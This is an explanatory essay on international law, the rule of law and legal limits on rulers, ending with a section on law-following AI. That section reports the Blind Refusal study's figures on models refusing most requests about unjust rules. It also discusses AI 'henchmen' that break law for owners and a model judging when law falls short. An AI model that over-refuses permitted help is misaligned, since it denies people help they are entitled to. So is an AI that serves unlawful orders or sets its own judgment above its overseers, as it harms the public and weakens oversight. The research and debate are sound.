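| Country | IMF votes, 2025 | World population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 4% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| China | 6.1% | 17% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 1% |
| India | 2.6% | 18% |

The most important decisions, including changes to these shares, need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them on its own. In 2023 members agreed to raise their contributions by half without changing their relative shares.

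Countries that finance the IMF can fairly ask for a say in how it uses their money, and they might contribute less if borrowers controlled it. But the IMF also influences its borrowers' taxes, subsidies and public spending. A government that has run out of foreign currency agrees to the loan's conditions because it has few alternatives, much as Robert Hale's penniless worker agrees to a wage.

### Are investment tribunals biased?

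Developing countries resisted strong protection for foreign investors in 1974, but then signed well over a thousand treaties that provided it. The law professor Andrew Guzman suggested in 1998 that each government did better by offering protection its rivals did not, although all might have done better by refusing together. Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett found in 2013 that many governments understood the treaties poorly and became cautious about signing more only after an investor brought a claim against them.

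These treaties usually let an investor sue a government before private arbitrators. The sums can be enormous. In July 2019 a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay a mining company nearly $6 billion, about as much as the IMF had agreed to lend Pakistan that same month. (The two sides later settled.)

Critics suspect investment treaty arbitrators of favouring rich countries and their companies. In an early count of awards up to June 2006, Susan Franck found that investors from high-income countries brought about 90% of cases, and that 70% were against countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. But investors lost more often than they won, according to *Is Investment Treaty Arbitration Biased Against Developing Countries?* (2011). In *Development and Outcomes of Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2009), Franck found no statistically significant relationship between a country's level of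 development and its results in arbitration. She concluded that the system as a whole worked fairly.

That conclusion was too confident, because she had only about 50 final awards. If 35 of them concerned developing countries and 15 developed ones, the win rates would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. *Poor States or Poor Governance?* (Behn, Berge and Langford, 2018) used far more cases and found that investors do worse against richer countries. *International arbitration of investment disputes* (Donaubauer and Nunnenkamp, 2018) found the same, and also that a stronger rule of law at home helps a country win.

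Unbiased tribunals could produce this pattern. Countries with weak courts and disorganised ministries may break their promises to investors more often, and richer countries can hire better lawyers. Behn and colleagues found that secure property rights and impartial officials might explain why wealthier countries do well. Win rates are as hard to interpret here as in domestic courts, because nobody knows the merits of the cases that settled.

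Two other kinds of evidence avoid that problem but point in different directions. Van Harten's *Arbitrator Behaviour in Asymmetrical Adjudication* found that arbitrators tended to side with investors on disputed questions about their own jurisdiction, especially investors from the main Western capital-exporting countries. Such rulings let more claims proceed, and a poor government has to pay to fight them even if it eventually wins. *The David Effect* (2017) gave 257 arbitrators an invented dispute, varying details such as the wealth of the country. They were more willing to make a losing investor pay the country's legal costs if the country was poor. The two results are compatible, because arbitrators may sympathise with a poor country over costs and still favour investors on larger questions.

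Pelc's *What Explains the Low Success Rate of Investor-State Disputes?*, which examined 742 disputes, reports that most claims now challenge regulation in democracies and that such claims have become much less likely to succeed. In 2016 the tobacco company Philip Morris lost its case against Uruguay's cigarette warnings and had to pay $7 million towards the country's costs.

Investment treaties are one-sided even when the arbitrators who apply them are impartial. A foreign mining company can use a treaty to sue a government over a new environmental rule, but villagers downstream of the mine usually can't use it to sue the company. The stronger complaint is therefore about the treaties' terms, which poor countries accepted when they signed, rather than about biased arbitrators.

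Weak countries may still be better off with arbitration than without it. In 1902 British, German and Italian warships blockaded Venezuela because it had not paid its debts. In 2019 arbitrators ordered Venezuela to pay ConocoPhillips more than $8 billion for taking over the company's oil projects. In January 2026, after President Trump had accused Venezuela of stealing American oil, American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. A Venezuelan could reasonably object to all three actions and still prefer arbitration, because Venezuela could contest and delay the arbitrators' order.

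### Divide and rule

Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states also gain from having many separate treaties and organisations. Suppose that ten island states care most about fishing and ten cotton-growing states care most about farm subsidies. In a single assembly, each group could vote for the other's proposal, as Tullock's farmers did for one another's roads. If different ministries negotiate separate treaties on the two subjects in different cities, neither group has anything to offer the other.

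Benvenisti and Downs describe four strategies that powerful states use to keep international law fragmented. These states prefer narrow agreements to broad ones, negotiate them at one-off meetings, limit the independence of international officials and judges, and move to another forum when the old one becomes too responsive to weaker states. Benvenisti and Downs accept that much of the fragmentation began by accident, but because it looks accidental, nobody has to take responsibility for it.

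Their earlier case study, *Distributive Politics and International Institutions* (2004), examines drug patents. Between 1985 and 1992, acting on complaints from American companies and trade groups, the United States opened more than ninety cases under a law that let it threaten foreign countries with tariffs, partly to make them protect intellectual property. The World Trade Organization (WTO) then adopted the TRIPS agreement, which set patents at twenty years, the term American drug companies had proposed. TRIPS lets governments license cheap copies of a drug in an emergency, but during the AIDS crisis many feared that the United States or Europe would retaliate if they did.

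Defenders of TRIPS argue that patents pay for research, including on diseases such as malaria. Benvenisti and Downs use a model by the economist Elhanan Helpman to counter that stronger patents raise prices in poor countries and may eventually reduce innovation, because a company with a protected drug has less reason to replace it.

TRIPS does not fit the theory of fragmentation very well, though. It came out of a huge negotiation that also covered farming and textiles, where, according to the theory, weaker states should be able to trade votes. They still did badly, because they needed access to American and European markets more than the Americans and Europeans needed theirs.

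Recent events fit the theory better. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most of the world and negotiated with countries one at a time. That October, Malaysia and Cambodia signed agreements that left most of their exports facing a 19% tariff. Since 1969 the law has treated a treaty as void if one side obtained it by unlawful force, but developing countries failed to get that rule to cover economic pressure. China also prefers to deal with countries separately, and Benvenisti's *International Law in the Age of Bilateralism* describes it as close to perfecting the method.

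### What weaker states have won

International law also gave colonised peoples an argument that their rulers found hard to reject. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination. The vote was 89 to none, with Britain, France and Portugal abstaining. The resolution made colonial rule harder to justify in public, though armies, strikes and bankrupt treasuries did more to end the empires.

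Anghie's work began with a small country's legal victory. As a research assistant, he helped prepare Nauru's case against Australia, which had administered the Pacific island and mined it for phosphate until much of it was uninhabitable. He came to think that international law had developed many ways of blocking claims over colonial exploitation. But in 1992 the ICJ agreed to hear Nauru's claim, and in 1993 Australia settled for 107 million Australian dollars.

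The Court's advisory opinions are not directly binding, but they can also help weaker states. In July 2025 it advised unanimously that states have a duty under customary law to prevent serious harm to the climate, and that breaking this duty may require compensation. Vanuatu led the campaign for the opinion after a group of Pacific law students proposed it. The duty's basis in custom matters because a state can leave a climate treaty, as Trump ordered the United States to do in January 2026, but cannot leave customary law. Custom bound new states to old property rules for the same reason, and it may now bind the largest polluters.

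Tax negotiations show that weaker states can also open a new forum, but cannot make the strongest state attend. Rich countries have long written the rules for taxing multinational companies through the OECD. In November 2023, at the urging of African governments, a UN committee voted by 125 to 48 to begin work on a tax convention, with most rich countries against. The vote was a victory for weaker states over control of the forum. But the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and in January 2026 the OECD's tax group agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of its global minimum tax.

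### What TWAIL wants

Anghie is a leading member of Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a loose network of scholars whose members usually date it to a 1997 conference at Harvard. In *What Is TWAIL?*, Makau Mutua (2000) calls the present system "predatory" and illegitimate, meaning that it has no right to obedience. He says the movement aims to expose how law keeps non-Europeans subordinate, design an alternative and end underdevelopment. He is suspicious of rules presented as universal that come from Europe, and he counts human rights law among them. Some researchers propose human rights law as the fallback for AI systems where national law is unjust.

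B. S. Chimni's 2006 manifesto is more specific. He wants to make international institutions and multinational companies accountable, let workers move across borders more freely, and treat control over natural resources as a right of peoples rather than states. He is also more willing than Mutua to use the language of human rights.

Alvarez admires TWAIL's criticism but doubts that it can guide a decision. In a post on Opinio Juris, *My Summer Vacation (Part III)* (2010), he asked what its scholars would tell a member of the Security Council who wanted to help the International Criminal Court arrest Sudan's president. Many of them, at a conference in Paris, seemed to favour doing nothing because they distrusted both the Council and the Court. Alvarez thought this immoral when people were being killed. A commenter replied that scholars can use an institution they dislike. This is true, and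 the TWAIL conference is an example, since it took place among the old universities of a colonial power.

Naz Modirzadeh, who accepts TWAIL's history of international law, made a similar complaint in a 2023 article on the movement's "unfulfilled promise". She quotes a legal adviser to a Middle Eastern government who found TWAIL "totally useless" in his work, because he already knew that law served the powerful and wanted to know what to do about it. She thinks the movement has never decided whether it aims to strengthen Third World states or to protect people from them.

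That choice is unavoidable if consent is the standard. Ecuador left the main investment arbitration system in 2009, and a new government rejoined in 2021. When the government asked voters in April 2024 to accept international arbitration more widely, about 65% said no.

The Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean are a harder case. Britain separated them from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent, then removed the inhabitants to make room for an American military base. In 2019 the ICJ advised by 13 votes to 1 that Britain should give the islands up. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty that would return them to Mauritius, with a 99-year lease on the base. The treaty was a success for a small state, but many Chagossians complained that neither government had asked them what they wanted. They would have had a claim of their own on Chimni's view of sovereignty, but under the ordinary law of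 treaties the two governments' signatures were enough.

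## Can law bind the powerful people who make it?

Mauritius could never have taken the Chagos Islands from Britain by force, but a court sided with it, and Britain later signed a treaty to give up the islands. If law only reflected what the powerful wanted, cases like this would be rare. The best-known argument that law can restrain the people who make it comes from the Marxist historian E. P. Thompson, at the end of a book about one of the harshest statutes in English history.

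### The Black Act

In the early 1720s gangs of men with blackened faces hunted deer in the forests and parks of Berkshire and Hampshire. In May 1723 the Whig-controlled Parliament responded with the Black Act, which created about fifty new capital offences, including stealing deer, cutting down trees and setting fires. If the government named a suspect and he did not surrender within forty days, the authorities could hang him without trial.

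Thompson told the story in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975). Cole (2001) explains in *An Unqualified Human Good* that Thompson saw it as a conflict between two kinds of property right. Country people had long held rights to graze animals and cut turf on land that others owned. Landowners wanted full control, and as they got it, using those rights became a crime, and the people who lost them received little or no compensation. Thompson called the Act "a bad law, drawn by bad legislators". Other historians put more weight on the gangs' violence or on the government's fear of a Jacobite rising, and Thompson himself presumed that the hunters were rough men.

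The book grew out of the project that produced Hay's essay on capital statutes. Thompson's wife Dorothy, also a historian, told him he was coming too close to dismissing law as a mere tool of class power. He added an afterword of about a dozen pages, which is now much better known than the rest of the book.

Thompson argued that the rulers wanted the law to make their power look just, but that a law which always favoured them would "mask nothing, legitimize nothing". The courts therefore had to follow their own rules, and sometimes to be just. Tenants who could afford a lawyer occasionally won. The rulers had become "prisoners of their own rhetoric", and they sometimes accepted defeat rather than break their own rules. In 1794, the government tried three leading radicals for treason and let them go when juries acquitted them. Thompson concluded that the rule of law, by which he meant effective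 limits on power, was "an unqualified human good".

Hay's theory depends on labourers having believed in the law, which is hard to prove, while Thompson's depends only on rulers having thought that breaking it openly would harm them. That seems likely, since gentlemen relied on the same courts in their quarrels with each other and with the Crown.

But the restraint applied much more to how the rulers used the law than to which laws they passed. Parliament passed the Black Act in the proper way. The year after the treason trials, it widened the law of treason and restricted public meetings.

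### Horwitz's reply

Morton Horwitz reviewed the book in 1977 and could not understand how "a Man of the Left" had reached this conclusion. He agreed that the rule of law restrains power, but objected that "it also prevents power's benevolent exercise". A government that wants to redistribute land has to respect the landlords' rights too. Horwitz added that equal procedures help people who are rich and clever enough to use them, and lead everyone to judge a decision by how officials reached it rather than by its results.

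India illustrates the first problem. In March 1951 a court struck down the state of Bihar's law for taking over large estates, because it compensated big landlords at a lower rate than small ones. Three months later Parliament amended the constitution to protect land reform. The rule of law had delayed redistribution, but a large enough majority could still get it by lawful means. In 1975 Indira Gandhi's government used the same power to amend the constitution to put her own disputed election beyond the reach of the courts.

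In *Critical Legal Studies and the Rule of Law*, Tushnet separates the rule of law from the protection of existing property, pointing out that a progressive tax can redistribute a great deal under rules that everyone knows in advance. This answers Horwitz where the constitution leaves property to the legislature, but not where judges read strong property rights into it, as they did in *Lochner*. Cole adds that Thompson was defending equal application of the rules, not the rules themselves. The foresters would have benefited from more of that protection, since they lost property without proper compensation.

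### Why a ruler might accept limits

Thompson's explanation depends on rulers who care how they look. In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explained limits on government as a problem of coordination among citizens. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Farmers and merchants each have 8, and a ruler wants to take 2 from each group. Resisting costs a group 1, and the ruler fails only if both resist. The farmers' result comes first:

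| | Merchants resist | Merchants give in |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers resist | 7, 7 | 5, 6 |
| Farmers give in | 6, 5 | 6, 6 |

Both groups do best if both resist, but neither wants to resist alone. If the farmers think the merchants will join them with probability *p*, they can expect 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from resisting and 6 from giving in, so they should resist only if *p* is more than a half.

The ruler is therefore fairly safe as long as the farmers think a new tax is an outrage and the merchants think it is only a nuisance. A public rule that only Parliament may raise taxes gives both groups the same test, and each knows that the other has it. If the ruler expects them to act on it, she won't try the tax. The rule can work without being perfectly fair or having anyone's consent, provided both groups recognise a breach and would rather defend the rule than live without it. Soldiers and officials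 face a similar problem when they get an unlawful order. A ruler who could replace them with AI systems that obeyed every order would escape this check.

Coordination is harder when the ruler attacks one group and bribes the other. Suppose she takes 4 from the farmers and gives 1 of it to the merchants. The merchants end up with 9 if they accept and 7 if they help the farmers resist, so they have a reason to help only if they may need help later. If accepting the bribe meant that the ruler picked a new victim every year by tossing a coin, the merchants would average 6.5 a year instead of their original 8, and within two years they would regret accepting.

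But if she always picks on the farmers, the merchants never regret it. The theory therefore predicts that law will protect people badly if others neither like them nor expect to share their fate. That fits Louisiana after 1896, where nearly all black voters disappeared from the rolls while the Fifteenth Amendment remained in force.

A ruler may also want limits because they make her promises believable. A lender who wants to earn 5% on average, and who thinks there is a 10% chance that the king will repay nothing, has to charge about 17%. Charles II had stopped paying his bankers in 1672. In a 1989 article, Weingast and the economic historian Douglass North argued that the Revolution of 1688 solved this problem by giving Parliament control over taxes and, later, by making judges secure in their jobs. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and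 the interest rate it paid fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. On this account, accepting limits made the English state much stronger.

Gregory Clark objected in 1996 that returns on land and private loans show no break around 1688. He argued that private property had been secure for at least a century before. This is strong evidence against the claim that the Revolution prepared the way for industry by making property safe, but weaker evidence against the claim about government debt. David Stasavage found that lenders charged the government less interest when the Whigs, whom many of them supported, controlled Parliament. If he is right, lenders trusted their friends in power at least as much as the new institutions. The Whigs later passed the Black Act, so limits on the king did little for people who had no friends in Parliament.

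### Courts in the service of autocrats

Autocrats also need investors to trust them, which is one reason many of them maintain functioning courts. *Rule by Law* (2008), a collection edited by Tom Ginsburg and Tamir Moustafa, gives other reasons. Courts can catch corrupt junior officials, make the imprisonment of opponents look legitimate, and take the blame for unpopular decisions.

Moustafa's main case is Egypt, whose Supreme Constitutional Court dates from 1979. The government had nationalised much of the economy under Gamal Abdel Nasser and now wanted investors back, so it gave the new court real independence. The judges protected property as intended, but they also struck down two election laws. The legal challenges led President Hosni Mubarak to dissolve parliament in 1987 and 1990. The judges were careful not to interfere with the special courts that the government used against its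 most serious opponents. In 2001 Mubarak appointed a loyal chief justice from outside the court, who soon brought in more judges.

The first twenty years of this story fit Thompson's account. A ruler set up a court for his own purposes and then found it a nuisance. But the court restrained the government only in matters where the government could tolerate losing, and even that restraint eventually ended.

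In other countries, elected leaders have used law to remove the limits on themselves. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls this *autocratic legalism*, and her main example is Hungary. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and, under the existing electoral system, 68% of the seats, which was enough to change the constitution. It then changed the rules so that it could choose constitutional judges without opposition votes, and raised the number of those judges from 11 to 15. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of them, including many court presidents. The European Union's highest court ruled against the lower retirement age in 2012, but most of the judges never got their old posts back. Under new election rules, Fidesz kept two thirds of the seats in 2014 with only 45% of the vote.

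Many of these rules had a respectable model in some other democracy, so each was easy to defend on its own. This is a problem for Weingast's farmers and merchants, who need a clear breach to react to. A tax without Parliament's approval is a clear breach, but a lower retirement age for judges sounds like a routine reform. Scheppele advises people to look at how the changes work together, especially whether they make the government harder to remove.

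Fidesz's supporters could answer that voters had given it the power to do all this. Anyone who thinks law gets its authority from elections will find it hard to say what was wrong with the first few steps. The later ones are easier to criticise, because by then the party was rewriting the rules to help itself get re-elected. Such a strategy can also fail. In Poland, a similar government took over the constitutional court after 2015 but lost its majority in the 2023 election.

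### Which limits hold?

Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg have tested whether constitutional rights change what governments do. In a 2016 study of 186 countries, they found that governments respected the rights to form unions and political parties more where the constitution included them, but found no such effect for rights people exercise individually, such as free speech. Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) reports that constitutional protection also makes a difference for religious freedom, but that bans on torture do not seem to reduce torture.

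Their explanation resembles Weingast's and Olson's. A union or a church has members, money and lawyers, and can quickly tell thousands of people that the government has broken a promise, but a prisoner whom the police are torturing can't. Strong unions and churches can also get their rights into a constitution, so the results may partly reflect power these groups already had rather than power the written rights gave them.

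The World Justice Project, an organisation with close ties to American lawyers, tries to measure the rule of law. *Why is the rule of law recession accelerating?* says its index covers 143 countries and draws on more than 215,000 household surveys and 4,100 surveys of lawyers and other experts. In the 2025 edition, scores fell in 68% of countries, and Pingen (2025), in *WJP 2025 Index Shows Sharp Acceleration of Global Rule-of-Law Decline*, notes that it was the eighth year in a row in which more countries declined than improved. Russia had the largest fall and Venezuela ranked last. The United States ranked 27th and had the sixth-largest fall. Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens* attributes the US fall to weaker rights, weaker limits on government, and a belief that officials get away with misconduct.

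Tushnet considers the index ideological because it counts secure property as part of the rule of law and because readers are asked to imagine an investor choosing a country. The complaint is fair for the total score, but less so for its first component, limits on government power. A bigger problem for that component is that it relies on surveys, and people's opinions of their government may depend on whether they voted for it.

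### American courts and the president

The United States recently provided a more direct test. In 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute, to impose tariffs on most of the world. The rates began at 10% and, according to the American Society of International Law, reached 145% on some Chinese goods. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the statute did not allow any tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). Trump had appointed two of the six justices in the majority. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's sweeping 'Liberation Day' tariffs* (2026) called the ruling a rare rebuke after a series of wins for the president at the Court.

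The government obeyed the ruling. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that the government owed importers $166 billion and had paid back more than $115 billion by August. This is hard to explain if law merely follows power. A president lost his main economic policy because judges, including some he had appointed, thought a statute did not authorise it.

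After the ruling, Trump immediately imposed a 10% tariff under a different law, a 1974 statute that allows it for 150 days. In July, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that trade lawyers were confident he would replace it with larger tariffs under another part of the same statute, which requires the government to find that a country trades unfairly. The ruling limited how quickly and freely he could impose tariffs more than it reduced the tariffs themselves.

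The benefits were also uneven, as Horwitz would have expected. Large importers got their refunds first, while thousands of small ones struggled with the paperwork or could not afford to sue. The government argued that only importers who had sued should get refunds, but in October a court let the others proceed in a class action. Shoppers who had paid higher prices had no claim of their own. *The Supreme Court Blocked Trump's Tariffs* (2026), from Balls & Strikes, a site that campaigns for court reform, complains that companies are keeping the refunds.

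The government has obeyed much less reliably in immigration cases. In March 2025 it deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden his deportation there in 2019. The Supreme Court told the government in April to facilitate his release, and the government brought him back in June to face criminal charges. In September 2026 a Trump-appointed judge found officials in contempt for twice sending a 19-year-old asylum seeker back to El Salvador, the second time despite three court orders. Raw Story's *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt* (2026) relays a Politico reporter's account of the ruling.

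In April 2026, the legal publication Lawfare listed 300 immigration cases in which the government had not complied with a court order. By December the number had reached 1,444, as Pompilio (2026) reports in *1,444 Cases*. We can't calculate a rate of noncompliance without knowing how many orders the government obeyed, and a missed deadline is less serious than an unlawful deportation. But the total is too large to blame on a few careless officials.

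Weingast's theory would predict roughly this contrast with the tariffs. Tariffs hurt companies and shoppers all over the country, many of whom could vote, donate or sue, whereas most voters will never need protection from deportation. Court orders against tariffs are also easier to obey, because the government can stop collecting a tariff by changing its instructions to customs officers. Immigration orders concern thousands of separate people in crowded detention centres, so some of the violations may come from disorganisation, but disorganisation can hardly explain a deportation that broke three orders.

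Judges can hold disobedient officials in contempt, but De La Hoz (2026), in *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet*, found in February that few had done so. One difficulty is that the marshals who enforce court orders work for the Justice Department, and the president can pardon anyone convicted of criminal contempt. Appeals can also take a long time. A contempt case about flights that took Venezuelans to El Salvador in March 2025 was still unresolved in June 2026, when judges revived it, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ's defiance backfires as judges move to revive contempt case* (2026).

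Disobedience also harms the government's standing in court, which Galanter's account of repeat players helps to explain. The federal government wins more often than anyone else in the appeals courts, partly because judges normally presume that its officials act properly and tell the truth. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents why courts have stopped presuming this in many cases since January 2025. When a judge no longer trusts a government lawyer, the lawyer has to prove things she could once have simply stated, even when she is telling the truth.

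## What follows if AI systems treat existing law as authoritative?

Limits on rulers depend partly on subordinates who will not break the law for them. In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, admitted to a judge that deporting Kilmar Abrego Garcia had been a mistake, and he soon lost his job. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, would refuse to break the law only if someone had designed it to. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call an agent that will break the law for its owner an "AI henchman". They propose that the law should require law-following AI instead, at least in government and other high-stakes settings. Such an AI would be loyal to its owner but refuse to do anything illegal on the owner's behalf.

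### The case for law-following AI

Developers already try to make models do what users want. Some users want to commit fraud, so companies also train models to follow values the companies choose, which annoys people who don't share them. In 2024 Google's Gemini, which the company had adjusted to show a wider range of people, drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused Google of imposing its staff's politics. O'Keefe and colleagues would rather have most of the limits on models come from law. Law has the backing of elected institutions, and lawyers broadly agree that it is found in constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions. Courts can also settle disagreements about what the law requires, while no similar body can settle disagreements about ethics.

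The first of these reasons relies on electoral consent. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but think that no other single source of values in a republic has more legitimacy. They quote Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote that a bill must satisfy several bodies with different electorates, so that new laws are "the product of widespread social consensus".

The same bodies approved the sugar programme, and few of the people who pay for it have heard of it. Gorsuch was also writing in dissent, and objected that Congress had let the attorney general decide whom a criminal statute covered. His argument favours statutes over rules that officials write, so it gives little support to the regulations on the list of agreed sources. The hurdles that make a new statute hard to pass also make an old one hard to repeal, so a law may outlast the consensus behind it by decades.

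A footnote in the same article quotes a more careful version of the argument from John Nay, an early advocate of teaching law to AI. He grants that law reflects "the path-dependent structure of political power within a society" but still considers it the most democratic summary of people's values available. This argument seems better because it compares law with the alternatives. Organised groups may have too much influence over Congress, but the public has no vote at all on what an AI company writes for its models. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, likewise acknowledges that Congress is gerrymandered and the Supreme Court is unelected, but thinks other sources of values have worse problems.

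Legal alignment is the wider research field that uses legal rules, methods and concepts to guide AI systems. In a 2026 survey of the field, Kolt and colleagues address the critics' objection. They think a well-designed system should not obey laws that support slavery or genocide. Citing Derrick Bell, Roberto Unger and Duncan Kennedy, they find it harder to decide how a system should treat law that is not openly immoral but reflects or amplifies existing inequality. One of their examples is a tax that falls mainly on a minority too weak to change it through elections. They leave the question open, but warn that AI systems might magnify the law's biases as well as copy them.

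Boeglin answers the same objection by arguing that if law entrenches an unfair distribution of power, people should reform it for everyone. He sees no reason to give AI different rules from our own. That would be a good answer if AI systems obeyed the law the way people do.

### How machine obedience differs from ours

Legislators know that people constantly break minor rules. Suppose a city fines anyone who rents out a room without a permit $500, and catches one offender in twenty. The average fine per offence is $25, which may be about what the council thought it deserved. If everyone rents out rooms through AI agents that refuse to list one without a permit, nobody can commit the offence. The law becomes much stricter in effect, though the council never voted to change it.

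O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe this risk as near-perfect enforcement. Their example is European data-protection law, which authorities enforce selectively. Automatic compliance could give rarely enforced rules practical effect, even though lawmakers never meant to apply them so aggressively. Kolt and colleagues add that a self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law would not speed to a hospital in an emergency.

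Automatic compliance would not necessarily hurt mainly the weak, because lax enforcement often helps the strong. If Walmart did underpay Sheri Shelton and thousands of other drivers, a payroll agent that refused to underpay them would have helped them more than their right to arbitration. The World Bank's figures on women's legal position also support this point, since they show a large gap between laws on paper and their enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect that a state that could trust AI agents to obey the law would have less reason to search and watch their owners.

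A second difference is that law-following AI could prevent legal challenges that begin with someone breaking the law. In 1892 Homer Plessy took a seat in a whites-only railway carriage by arrangement with a civil rights committee, so that his arrest would bring the segregation law before the courts. He lost, but the method later worked for others. An AI booking agent that followed the law would not have sold him the seat. American courts will sometimes review a law before anyone has broken it, but the challenger usually has to show a real threat of prosecution, which would be hard if software had made the law impossible to break.

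Widespread disobedience can also be evidence that a law has lost its support. When the Supreme Court struck down Texas's ban on gay sex in 2003, it noted that states had rarely enforced such bans against adults in private. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and they do not want agents to comply perfectly with every law, but they leave open how much disobedience to allow.

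Finally, one model may interpret the law for millions of people. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that models already act like judges, since they have to choose between readings of a rule when past cases support more than one. In the earlier example of the metal press with only a warning light, suppose no court has ruled on it yet. A thousand factory owners with their own lawyers will get different advice, and some will fit a proper guard to be safe. If they all consult the same model, they will get the same answer, and a wrong answer will put all their workers in danger.

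O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would decide, as Holmes's bad man does, though without counting on bribes or a pardon. This would tie the agents' reading of the law to human judges, but it would also give more power to Galanter's repeat players, the parties who litigate often. Today, an insurer that settles its weak cases and fights its strong ones gets a precedent that other lawyers may not notice. With predictive agents, the same precedent could within days change the conduct of every factory that uses them.

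O'Keefe and colleagues recognise a related danger, that a single trial judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would reduce the influence of one judge's peculiar views, but it would not affect which cases the insurer chose to fight.

### Do current models already obey too much?

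Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested how models respond when a rule does not seem to deserve obedience. They had one model write 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule. In most of them something was wrong with the rule or its use:

- the body that imposed it had no right to;
- its content was unfair or absurd;
- somebody was applying it unfairly;
- the rule was sound but the user had a good reason to break it.

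The remaining cases were controls, in which the rule was fair and the user had no such excuse. In one case, a journalist under an authoritarian government asked for help evading censorship.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. They counted a response as help only if the user could act on it to get around the rule.

| | Helped | Refused or deflected |
|---|---|---|
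| Rules with a defect, or a good reason to break them | 24.6% | 75.4% |
| Fair rules | 4.2% | 95.8% |

The models distinguished between the two kinds of request by about 20 percentage points, but mostly refused both. Even when the researchers excluded requests for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system, models refused 59.6% of requests to evade the defective rules or make a justified exception. The models that helped more often with such requests were not necessarily better at telling the two kinds apart. Grok 4 helped with 58% of them and the GPT-5.4 models with fewer than 11%, but Grok 4 also helped with a third of requests to evade fair rules.

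Pattison and colleagues report that models discussed what might be wrong with the rule in more than half of these cases, and often refused anyway. This finding is less secure than the refusal rate. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified all the responses, and two people checked 200 of its classifications. They nearly always agreed with it about whether a response had helped, but much less about whether a response had seriously discussed the rule. GPT-5.4 counted too many responses as serious discussion.

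The study's headline figure is also limited as evidence about law, because only 256 of the 1,290 rules came from governments. The rest came from employers, landlords, schools, clubs and so on. The study deliberately excluded requests for help with a complaint or a lawsuit, so a model counted as refusing if it told a tenant how to challenge a rule in court but did not help her break it. Many lawyers would have given her the same advice. The test also made the user's story true and the injustice obvious. In actual use, a model cannot check whether a landlord is discriminating, and a user who wants to cheat an honest landlord has good reason to accuse him of it.

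Even so, three refusals in four is a lot when the injustice is obvious. Pattison and colleagues point out that people used to get advice about bad rules from public forums, where others with the same problem could read it. If they now ask a model in private and it refuses, the advice may disappear for everybody.

### What developers tell their models

None of these models was a law-following AI in O'Keefe's sense, but their developers had given them instructions about law. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec. The 2024 draft, in *Introducing the Model Spec*, told models not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version kept the heading "Comply with applicable laws" but began with the narrower rule that the assistant must not itself "engage" in such activity. Explaining how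 tenants get round an eviction rule would break the first version but perhaps not the second. A separate passage tells models to be more careful when a user reveals an illicit purpose.

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI rules out overriding its more important principles to suit a particular customer or country, though it only encourages outside developers who build on its models to do the same. It makes an exception for legal compliance, so a national law can apparently override a principle that local custom could not. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, but the main changes announced in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern subjects such as teenagers and false premises, not law. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not want models to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative, but to follow a chain of command that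 includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model that disregarded a statute because it thought people would be better off would presumably be exceeding its role.

Anthropic leaves more to its model's judgement. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among many values for Claude to weigh, including privacy and individual freedom. Anthropic asks Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, who normally follows the relevant laws. Claude must also refuse to help a business act in clearly illegal ways against its customers, for example by discriminating against them. But Anthropic warns that existing laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power, or may change in ways that encourage them, and it does not want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on what the law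 requires.

Both approaches leave much to the company's discretion. OpenAI defers more to law, but it decided how far to defer. Anthropic's wording would let Claude resist a seizure of power by legal means, of the kind that worried Hungarian judges, but it also means that a model decides when the law is no longer good enough.

### How much law should an agent follow?

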